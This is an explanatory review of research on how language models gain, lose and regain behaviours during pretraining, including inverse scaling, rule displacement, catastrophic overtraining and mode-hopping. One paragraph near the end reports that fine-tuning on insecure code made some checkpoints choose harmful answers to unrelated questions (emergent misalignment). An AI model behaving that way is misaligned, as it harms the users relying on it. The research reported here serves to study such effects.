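| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeated pattern | Continuing the pattern | Decline, steeper in larger models |
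| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its expected value | Judging it by whether it won | Decline, steeper in larger models |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning given in the prompt | Using the ordinary meaning | Decline in the two largest models |
| Repetitive Algebra | Give the answer that most of the examples share | Copying the answer to the last example | Decline in the largest model |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence with its mistake | Correcting the mistake | Decline in the largest model |

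The other four tasks showed no clear trend in Pythia. McKenzie and colleagues had also followed Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion parameters through 400 billion tokens of training. According to Michaelov and Bergen, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models both began to decline on negated questions, rounding numbers and choosing useful information. Only the 52-billion-parameter model began to decline on the fourth task, Resisting Correction. Performance on a task can therefore decline in larger models even if it shows no clear trend in smaller ones.

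In these tasks, a habit that usually helps the model predict text leads to the wrong answer. In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always leads to "fonder", so learning the quotation lowers the loss. In Memo Trap, the model is instructed to end it with "heavy" instead. As in the tea-and-milk example, the score can fall even if the model responds to the instruction as strongly as before, because its memory of the quotation has grown stronger.

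McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of inverse scaling: memorized text that overrides the prompt, imitation of faults in the training text, an easier task that resembles the real one, and examples that suggest the wrong rule. The last applies to Hindsight Neglect, where every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, but the final bet breaks the pattern. Michaelov and Bergen found that these categories didn't clearly separate tasks where performance declined from those where it didn't.

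Models may do better on TruthfulQA early in training because they haven't yet learned the misconceptions it tests, not because they know the true answers, so the later decline may not be the loss of an ability. Resisting Correction is a more convincing case of loss, because the 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best at copying the sentences before its score dropped fairly suddenly. However, each model size was trained only once. Performance on some of the prize-winning tasks also recovered in Google's larger PaLM models, so these results can't be used to predict the behavior of much larger models.

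### Standard benchmarks mostly keep improving

*ZGCM-1* (2026) gives a longer and more recent record, for a model with 7.4 billion parameters. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens, without fine-tuning. The table shows average percentage scores for groups of five checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Subject | 0.04–0.07 trillion tokens | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | 3.67–4.18 trillion |
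| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Question answering | 24.8 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| CSQA | Question answering | 19.0 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| Minerva Math | Mathematics | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Mathematics | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 |
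| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| WinoGrande | Reasoning | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

Scores on all 11 benchmarks rose from each group to the next, though often by less as training went on. On MMLU, for example, 92 percent of the total gain came by about 2.5 trillion tokens. The developers also added more code and mathematics to the training data after the first trillion tokens, so the later gains don't come from longer training alone.

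Scores at individual checkpoints were less regular. Three of the benchmarks used only 50 questions each, so one answer moved the score by two points, and a small drop between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of a decline. Averaging over five checkpoints can hide rapid reversals like those in OLMo3-32B. A broad benchmark can miss the loss of a single grammatical rule, such as Li and Sreedhar's pronoun rule.

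Lasting declines thus seem rare on standard benchmarks but common on tasks that people chose because larger models do worse on them. Neither group is a random sample of abilities, so these results don't show how common lasting declines are overall. Standard benchmarks mostly test whether a model knows an answer or can work it out, and seldom penalize it for following patterns common in ordinary text.

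### The match with human reading times

People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. They then test how much adding surprisal to simpler information, such as word length, improves predictions of reading times.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best…*, compared surprisal (how improbable each word is under the model) from eight Pythia models with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. Most of the models predicted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and then got worse as training continued. By the end of training, larger models predicted reading times less well than smaller ones. Much smaller models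 that the researchers trained themselves peaked at around 2,000 steps and then levelled off.

According to *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), learning rare words at first made language models' surprisal a better predictor of human reading times. After step 1,000, surprisal for these words kept falling and the errors in predicted reading times grew. Without losing any skill at predicting text, the models became better than people at predicting some words, especially rare ones.

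The figure of 2 billion tokens depends on how Pythia was trained. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained GPT-2 models with various batch sizes and found that the peak moved. On three of four sets of reading data, it came at about the time that specialized attention heads formed, namely induction heads and heads that link grammatically related words. These heads formed at anywhere from tens of millions of tokens in small models to about 2 billion in Pythia. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* independently places the sudden formation of induction heads at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five Pythia models it examined.

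The heads are probably not the whole cause. Switching them off one at a time gave mixed results, and the match also began to worsen in a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads. But when Aoyama and Wilcox used regularization during pretraining to suppress specialized heads, the later decline was smaller. They conclude that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns afterward.

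In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) attribute the peak to how much context readers use. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it. Readers usually move on from a word in under 250 milliseconds, which may be too soon for them to use everything they have read. Across Pythia and two other model families, and on two sets of reading data, checkpoints whose predictions were more like those of short n-grams generally matched reading times better. This is compatible with Aoyama and Wilcox's explanation, since specialized heads let a model use more distant words, but the evidence is only correlational.

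The decline doesn't occur on every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared 40 checkpoints of each. On news reports and encyclopedia-style passages, the match between surprisal and reading time peaked and then worsened as the models' predictions became less like those of n-gram models. On a detective novel, larger models matched reading time better than smaller ones late in training. Adding the largest model's surprisal improved the fit to total reading time on the novel by 2,642 units of log-likelihood, compared with 1,216 for the smallest model. On the encyclopedia-style passages, the improvement was 28 units for the largest model and 100 for the smallest.

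The humanlike predictions may also persist in a model's inner layers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a finding by Kuribayashi and colleagues that predictions read from inner layers can match human reading times better than the final output does.

### Late degradation in small models

Some small models get worse even at the task they are trained on. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia models on 50,000 tokens from their training corpus. The loss rose late in training in models with up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's score on SciQ, a benchmark of science questions, also fell from 79.6 percent at its best checkpoint to 73.4 percent at the last one.

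Godey and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vector from which a model computes its output. Pythia-160M multiplies a vector of 768 numbers by a matrix to get scores for about 50,000 tokens. If the vector held only one number, the model could rank the tokens in just one order or its reverse. With more numbers, the model can make more varied predictions, but it still can't produce every pattern that language requires. When the researchers attached new output layers to larger models, predictions became noticeably worse if the layers used fewer than about 1,000 independent directions.

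This limit explains why small models do worse than large ones, but not why a small model's performance would fall after improving. Godey and colleagues found a possible link in the output matrix. During training, its strength spread more evenly over the available directions, then a few directions suddenly became dominant around the time performance fell.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether this concentration causes the decline. They trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia model, except that its attention and feed-forward layers ran one after the other instead of in parallel. This model showed neither the late decline nor the sudden concentration. Another OLMo model, trained with smaller batches on less data, developed a highly concentrated output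 matrix without getting worse. Small size and a concentrated matrix are therefore not enough to cause the decline. The researchers suspect Pythia's parallel layers but haven't confirmed this.

Late degradation could instead explain the drop in Pythia-70M's induction score, and it could also explain why the smallest model that Tigges and colleagues studied got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Comparing when the induction score fell with when the loss rose would help test this explanation, though the score doesn't measure how much the model's copying suffered. Late degradation can't explain the results for the contest tasks or the reading times, where larger models tended to decline more than smaller ones.

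### The capacity to be fine-tuned

A model can keep improving as it trains while becoming harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were better on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. It also scored up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

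The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. Fine-tuning causes ordinary forgetting because it changes the data, but the amount of forgetting depends on how long pretraining lasted. In a controlled experiment, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

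A simplified network shows why. It has two layers and learns the components of its task one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning a component of size σ removes σ² from the loss. However, random changes to one layer now pass through the newly learned part of the other, which adds to the error. In the idealized case, the loss after adding noise changes by

2*d*γ²σ − σ²

where *d* is the number of dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. If 2*d*γ² is 0.5, learning a component of size 2 lowers this loss by 3, but learning one of size 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining on the small component still improves the original model, but makes the altered one worse.

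Fine-tuning with smaller weight changes can prevent the damage, though it may leave the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, but longer pretraining still eventually made performance worse on two of the six. It also made models fine-tuned on four of the six tasks worse at predicting ordinary web text.

The effect may depend on how many tokens a model has been trained on per parameter. In OLMo-1B it appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in OLMo-7B at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. They didn't establish that this ratio determines when the effect appears, but if it does, OLMo-7B would need over 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

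Other experiments support part of the result. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how much small disturbances during fine-tuning changed the resulting model. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable but sometimes made language models less stable. Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar problem with quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. After quantization, a 4-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens did worse than versions trained on fewer tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) contrasts catastrophic overtraining with earlier evidence that heavily trained models scale reliably. That evidence came mostly from models without further training, so the two findings don't conflict.

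The cause is less settled. The public OLMo checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints had both more training and a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to this fall, which increases sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. But Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, and longer training still increased sensitivity. Lowering the learning rate can therefore explain the difference between their models only if its effect grows with the length of the run.

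*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage from overtraining in OLMo-1B checkpoints by shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss during fine-tuning, instead of switching at once. The models still did well on the new task. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data also helped.

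## What happens inside a language model when one rule displaces another?

A language model can stop following a rule because a more common pattern comes to outweigh it. Li and Sreedhar show this with a pronoun rule that a small model learns and then loses. Dahiya and Blondin study the reverse, in which a wrong habit forms early and the right rule later replaces it. In both cases, training changes the parts of the network that drive the behaviour. These parts can also change while the behaviour stays the same.

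### The same rule in two kinds of text

The model that lost the pronoun rule was a four-layer transformer with 11.5 million parameters, trained on web text. When Li and Sreedhar trained the same kind of model on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, the rule lasted.

The researchers' conflict probe ("Sue cried because") sets the rule against the general preference for "he". The agreement probe ("Tom cried because") is the control, where the rule and the preference both favor "he". A model passes a prompt if it gives the right pronoun the higher probability. The researchers counted the rule as surviving if accuracy on the conflict probe ended at 0.8 or higher and the model also passed the agreement probe.

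They attribute the difference between the two corpora to support frequency, which is how often per token the training text shows a rule winning. For the pronoun rule, they counted how often "she" appeared within 16 tokens of a female cue. This happened about once every 600 tokens in TinyStories, but too rarely in the web text for their counter to measure reliably.

Each corpus had nine runs, covering three amounts of text and three random seeds. The pronoun rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the web runs, the best of which ended at 0.77 accuracy. The amount of text affected how far accuracy fell, but not whether the rule survived. On the full web corpus, the models still handled four rules with more support, including the choice between "a" and "an" and irregular past tenses. A rule about "himself" and "herself" failed there, as the pronoun rule did.

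Different training settings can't explain the result, because a TinyStories model trained with the web settings still scored 0.93. The web models also failed when a noun instead of a name indicated a girl, so the problem wasn't just lost information about particular names.

### How "he" comes to outweigh "she"

A model that ignored the name and always preferred "he" would pass the agreement probe. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the model still registers Sue as a girl's name. To see what had changed, Li and Sreedhar measured the contrast margin, averaged over prompts with girls' names:

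contrast margin = average of [ln P(she) − ln P(he)]

The margin is positive when the rule outweighs the general preference. In models trained on the full corpora, the margin ended at 3.68 on TinyStories, making "she" about 40 times as likely as "he", and at −0.52 on web text, making "she" about 0.6 times as likely as "he".

In two of the three full web runs, the margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy began to collapse at steps 2,800 and 3,000. In the third, the margin never rose high enough for the researchers to consider it reliable. They treat the close timing in the first two as evidence that the preference for "he" displaced the rule, but the two measures should change together almost by definition, because accuracy counts the prompts on which "she" beats "he" and the margin averages the same comparison.

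Inside the network, the last word of the prompt had almost no direct effect on the margin, so the models hadn't simply learned that "he" tends to follow "because". The attention and feed-forward layers first pushed towards "she" and later towards "he".

The researchers also tested whether they could read the gender of the name from the network's internal state at the point where it predicts the pronoun. By the end of training, they could 96 percent of the time in TinyStories models but only 56 percent of the time in web models, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This suggests the information no longer reaches that point in web models. But the figure for these models was between 50 and 64 percent even while they followed the rule, so the test probably misses some of the information they use.

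In the TinyStories models, a single head in the last layer produced most of the margin, and switching off that head removed nearly all of the margin. The final web models had no such head. When the researchers inserted the output of one component from a web model's best checkpoint into its final checkpoint, they recovered at most 38 percent of the lost margin. When they inserted the output of a single feed-forward layer from the final checkpoint into the best one, they reproduced at least half of the collapse. This would make sense if the rule needs several parts to work together, since breaking one part would then disable it.

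### The rule in larger public models

Li and Sreedhar ran the same probes on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and on OLMo-1B. All of them learned the pronoun rule early. The smaller Pythia models then lost it, with the largest drop in the smallest model, while those with 410 million parameters or more kept it. All the Pythia models trained on the same kind of text, so whether a rule survives must depend on model size as well as support frequency.

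Tigges and colleagues saw no such collapse when they tested Pythia on a similar task, in which "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should be followed by "he". Their scoring method may explain the difference. They averaged the score over prompts with male and female names. A general preference for "he" would raise the scores for male names and lower those for female names by about the same amount, so the average could stay high while the model got the female names wrong.

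### Changing the evidence for a rule

The two corpora differ in many ways besides support frequency. To change that alone, Li and Sreedhar edited TinyStories and trained new models on the edited versions. One set of edits changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. Changing 44 percent of cases made the two pronouns about equally common in that position. The average margin fell from 3.68 to 0.27, and only one of three runs kept the rule. When every case was changed, the margin fell to −2.99 and all three runs lost the rule. All three runs also lost it when 65 percent of cases were changed, but Li and Sreedhar discarded that result because the edit had damaged unrelated abilities in two of the runs.

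A second experiment changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. The original text had 485,862 correct cases and 20,731 incorrect ones. Changing half of the correct cases left 242,931 correct and 263,662 incorrect, or 0.92 correct cases for every incorrect one.

| Share of correct cases changed | Correct cases per incorrect case | Average final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.4 | 0.96 |
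| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell at every step, while scores for pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses hardly changed. This is the best evidence that the frequency of supporting cases matters, because everything else in the text stayed the same. The last row is unsurprising, since a model trained only on examples like "a apple" would not learn to write "an apple". The intermediate rows are more informative. With two thirds of the cases changed, models learned the rule and then lost it, as the web models had with pronouns.

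### Adding evidence back

Li and Sreedhar then tried to make the pronoun rule last in web text. They replaced some of the text with passages in which girls' names led to "she" and boys' names to "he". The added support ranged from one hundredth to three times the frequency of such support in TinyStories. No run kept the rule. One scored 0.92 on the conflict probe but failed the agreement probe because it had come to favour "she" in general.

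When the added support matched the TinyStories level, the average margin ended at 0.16 instead of −0.52, and a head that favoured "she" partly formed again. Tripling the added support lowered the margin to −0.28.

When the dose of extra passages was spread evenly over training, about a third of it arrived after the rule would normally have collapsed, so the researchers also tried giving a full dose within the first 2,400 steps. One of the three runs reached perfect accuracy while the extra passages continued but lost the rule after they stopped.

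Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore, but the two interventions are not exact opposites. The destructive edit changed the evidence about names used in the probes, whereas the added passages used other names so that models couldn't pass by memorization. Restoring the rule therefore also required generalizing from those names to the ones in the probes. This difference can't fully explain the result, because the run that briefly reached perfect accuracy did generalize to the probe names.

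The experiments also trained every model from scratch, so they show which rules survive training on a particular text, but not how hard it would be to remove a rule from a finished model or teach the rule again.

### Failed predictions and limits

Before examining the relevant data, Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions. Of these, 22 came true, 12 failed, and validity checks ruled out scoring the other 8. Their predictions about which rules would survive were more accurate than those about how much support a rule needs. For example, they expected the choice between "a" and "an" to survive when correct and incorrect cases were about equally common, but no run in that condition reached 0.8.

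Their theory was that a rule survives when its supporting cases outweigh the contrary ones. Among the web models, rules with a higher ratio of supporting to contrary cases tended to do better with the full corpus, but not with either smaller amount of text. The pronoun rule failed even though its ratio was higher than that of the "a" and "an" rule, which survived.

Part of the problem was that the counter included only single-token names and missed all the girls' names in the web text. A simpler count of adjacent words found 4,547 cases that support the pronoun rule and 9,908 that contradict it. That ratio of 0.46 fits the theory, but the researchers tried this count only after the first one had failed. It is therefore too early to predict whether a rule will last just by counting cases in web text.

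The main test of the pronoun rule on new prompts used only 12 conflict prompts, though a separate set of 864 gave similar results. The researchers edited the training data only for models with 11.5 million parameters and tried to restore only one rule. Since larger Pythia models keep the pronoun rule, adding evidence might work better in larger models.

### Other abilities that collapse in a small model

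In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar looked for similar reversals on a wider range of probes. They trained a model of the same size on text similar to TinyStories. Most abilities that depended on associations between words lasted. But on three of eight probes of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in every seed.

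| Probe | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb such as "can" | 87% | 66% |
| Ordering adjectives | 89% | 64% |

So even the kind of simple text in which the pronoun rule survived doesn't protect every ability. The researchers traced the collapse on sentence endings to the first three layers by moving internal states between the best and final checkpoints. This changed accuracy by 38 percentage points in one seed and 23 in another, though the second result was statistically weak.

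A different head was especially important in each of these two seeds. Some heads that interfered with one probe at the end of training helped with another. This suggests that they had taken on new roles, since a head that had simply deteriorated would be unlikely to help elsewhere. These results come from one small model and don't explain why the roles changed.

### A wrong habit that gives way to the right rule

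Pythia models do the opposite with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". During training, they tend to complete the sentence with the repeated name, John, before they switch to Mary. At its lowest, accuracy was 32 percent in the model with 160 million parameters, 29 percent in the one with 410 million, and 36 percent in the one with 1 billion.

These scores cover only the choice between the two names. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the wrong name a probability of 2.4 percent and the right one 1.2 percent. On almost 99 percent of prompts, its most likely next token was neither name. The model consistently preferred the wrong name to the right one, but it would rarely have written the wrong name.

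Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that caused this preference. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of the 144 heads and replaced each one's output at the end of the prompt with its average over other prompts in which no name was repeated. This improved the model's preference for the right name, and the same procedure worked in the two larger models.

To check that these heads were copying a name, the researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the heads' input at the first mention of John with information about a different name. The probability of John fell relative to that of the substituted name, so the heads were copying whichever name their input contained at that position.

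Later in training, another head learned to counteract this behavior. It attends from the end of the prompt to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's probability. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head gave this mention less than 1 percent of its attention at the lowest point, 85 percent a thousand steps later, and 93 percent at the end of training.

The researchers copied this head's final weights into the checkpoint where accuracy was lowest and changed nothing else. The margin in the table is the average logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the repeated name's, so a negative margin means the model favours the wrong name on average.

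| Parameters | Margin at the lowest point | Margin after the transplant | Margin at the end of training | Share of the improvement recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

Accuracy rose to between 69 and 89 percent. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 11 percent of the improvement. In the two smaller models, multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left accuracy below chance, so the head had to learn a new computation rather than just a stronger version of the old one.

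Other heads matter too. In the 410-million-parameter model, the recovered share rose to 88 percent when the researchers also transplanted eight heads that promote the right name. The finished 160-million-parameter model still chose the right name 78 percent of the time after they disabled its suppressing head.

### Why the wrong habit comes first

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression in ordinary pretraining, but two of their experiments suggest that the frequency of each pattern matters. In an artificial task, the answer to most three-symbol sequences was the last symbol. In the remaining 2 to 10 percent, the last symbol repeated the first, and the answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these rarer sequences dropped below chance at some point.

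The other experiment used encyclopedia text with sentences like the one about Mary and John mixed in. Without any such sentences, the model never learned the rule. When these sentences made up 5 or 15 percent of the training sequences, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered in all three seeds. At 30 percent, accuracy on new names did not dip, but it ended up lower.

Frequency also mattered for the pronoun rule, but there the model ended up following the common pattern. The difference may depend on how much the model gains from learning the exception, or how much capacity it needs to learn it. Neither study tested these explanations.

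A dip of this kind also occurred when Pythia had to repeat a fact from earlier in the prompt after reading a competing one. Accuracy fell from 57 percent at training step 512 to 8 percent at step 3,000, then ended at 92 percent. An attention head that later lowered the probability of the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip. The researchers found no comparable reversal in how models match verbs to subjects, so not every grammatical task develops this way.

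### Steady behaviour with changing heads

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M stayed good at the Mary-and-John task even as individual heads stopped contributing. They saw the same with successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". These heads help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The main successor head faded near the end of training, just as another head began to do the same job.

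The researchers worked out the steps of the final Mary-and-John circuit, then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints after the circuit had formed. This confirmed that the method stayed the same. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models, though the one for pronouns changed considerably even late in training. The researchers tested only simple tasks and one family of models, and they expect that harder tasks might allow more than one method.

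Sometimes the mechanism itself changes. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt pairs words with their opposites, for instance, such a head would convey "give the opposite" instead of copying a particular word. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. Inserting a function-vector head's average output raises the probability of the right answer, even though the shuffled examples no longer demonstrate the task.

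In seven Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads and then gradually stopped. No head changed in the opposite direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt kept rising, so a fading induction head doesn't mean the model is losing in-context learning.

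By the end of training, function-vector heads mattered more for these tasks than induction heads did. Switching off function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as switching off random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the later mechanism. Alternatively, a head could be doing both jobs, so that its induction score falls only because its attention is more divided. But switching off function-vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable damage, which is evidence against this second explanation. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so not all of them need to start with induction. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a better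 test, but the researchers haven't tried it. In the image-labelling networks, a similar test showed that the later strategy could form without the earlier one, even though the two shared a layer.

### What the final circuit can hide

Researchers who study only a finished model can wrongly conclude that the parts supporting the right answer always did so. In Pythia-160M, the heads that copied the wrong name at the lowest point later became helpful. The information that the model holds at the second mention of John also went from harmful to helpful. Replacing that information with random numbers improved the margin by 0.92 at the lowest point but reduced it by 4.13 at the end of training.

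Tigges and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that a circuit found at one checkpoint can explain other checkpoints. Their evidence doesn't conflict with these reversals, because they tested the circuit's stability only after all its parts had appeared. The wrong preference comes earlier, while the suppressing head is still almost inactive.

If a model has lost a rule, its final checkpoint may contain no clear circuit for it, as in the web-trained models without a dominant head for "she". Tracing the final model's important heads back through training misses heads that mattered only for a time. Dahiya and Blondin found the copying heads because they searched at the checkpoint where the model performed worst.

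## Do large language models switch back and forth between shallow and general behaviour?

The small models that lost the pronoun rule switched to the common pattern and kept following it. Wen and colleagues found that much larger models can switch back and forth throughout pretraining, following a surface pattern at one checkpoint and solving the task at the next. They call this mode-hopping. The swings are too large to be sampling error, but their cause is uncertain. A model that switches on one test often doesn't switch on another.

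### Tests that set a pattern against the task

The researchers studied two families of open models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). These models train on 9 to 90 times as much data as is optimal for a fixed computing budget, so the swings can't be due to too little training. The researchers compared only checkpoints from training on randomly shuffled text, leaving out the final training stages, which use different data.

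In each of their six tests, a shallow strategy leads away from the right answer.

| Test | What the prompt shows | Question | Shallow answer | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipped labels | Good reviews labelled negative, bad ones positive | Label for "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations that all have the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
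| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth against plausibility | Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Facts about a person | 90 ordinary facts about Hitler, such as his dog's name | Who is your doctor? | None defined | Theo Morell |

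In the first five tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of the right answer and the shallow one, so a model couldn't fail just by putting its answer in the wrong format.

The largest swing was on the successive-answers test with 32 solved sums in the prompt, where OLMo3-32B's score fell from 81 percent to 0 and recovered within about 40 billion training tokens. The test has 494 sums, so the sampling error in a score of 81 percent is only about two points.

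The results on facts about a person are less reliable. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, ranged from 20 to 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question but asked only five questions per person, so a change on one question could move the score by 20 points or more.

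Checkpoints also differed in how they generalized from fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned them on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, then asked them to name the city. The ability to do this came and went across checkpoints.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code. Some checkpoints then became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment, while others became slightly less likely to do so. This effect is also inconsistent in finished models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on minor features of the fine-tuning data, such as the length of the responses. The differences between checkpoints may therefore come partly from the fine-tuning test itself.

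### Noise, metrics and unstable training

Wen and colleagues checked whether the swings were specific to tests involving shallow patterns by running the same checkpoints on ten common datasets, where scores were stable. With the usual labels, for example, accuracy on classifying reviews and topics stayed between 80 and 100 percent, so the models could still do the basic task when no shallow pattern favoured a different answer.

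Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with up to 13 billion parameters and saw ordinary scores fluctuate persistently on eight of nine kinds of task. Larger models were not consistently steadier. However, over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was at most 2.9 percentage points on any kind of task, far less than a drop of 81 points.

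Many individual answers in that study kept alternating between right and wrong. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* likewise reports sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual texts while the overall loss falls smoothly. Such changes partly cancel out on a varied benchmark, but many answers could flip together on the successive-answer test because every prompt contains the same misleading cue.

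The metric could also exaggerate a small change. If the right answer went from slightly more likely than the shallow one to slightly less likely on every question, accuracy would fall from 100 percent to zero. Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis using the difference between the two probabilities, which would barely change in that case, and still found the swings. But this measure has the same limitation as the probe in the tea-and-milk example. It can't show whether the model became worse at subtraction or more inclined to continue the count.

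Another possibility is that training makes the weights fluctuate, so that a score depends on exactly which step the checkpoint comes from. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step on random documents. The probabilities hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01. The effect of a single step is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't rule out instability that builds up over many steps.

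*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how such instability can build up. The researchers made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical data. After 1,000 steps from a sensitive checkpoint, the copies had similar losses but disagreed about the most likely next token 27 percent of the time, compared with at most 1.5 percent from a stable checkpoint.

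This probably isn't the whole explanation for the swings in OLMo3-32B. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found only 2.3 percent disagreement after 1,000 steps. The changed answers also tended to cancel out. In one comparison with that model, 28 of 200 benchmark answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56 percent. A score of zero would require nearly all the answers to change in the same direction.

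If the weights were bouncing around a good solution, averaging several checkpoints should bring them closer to it. Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive OLMo3-32B checkpoints and found that the swings on successive answers became smaller but didn't disappear. Averaging more might have helped further, since Nishida and colleagues found that ordinary scores became steadier as they averaged more checkpoints, up to 20.

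### Competition for limited capacity

Wen and colleagues propose that shallow circuits, which form early in training, compete with general ones for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which kind wins. In the first version of their work, from May 2026, they wrote that the data in each stretch of training "decides" which circuits win. In the abstract of the later paper, they write only that it "may decide", although they still state in the introduction that it does.

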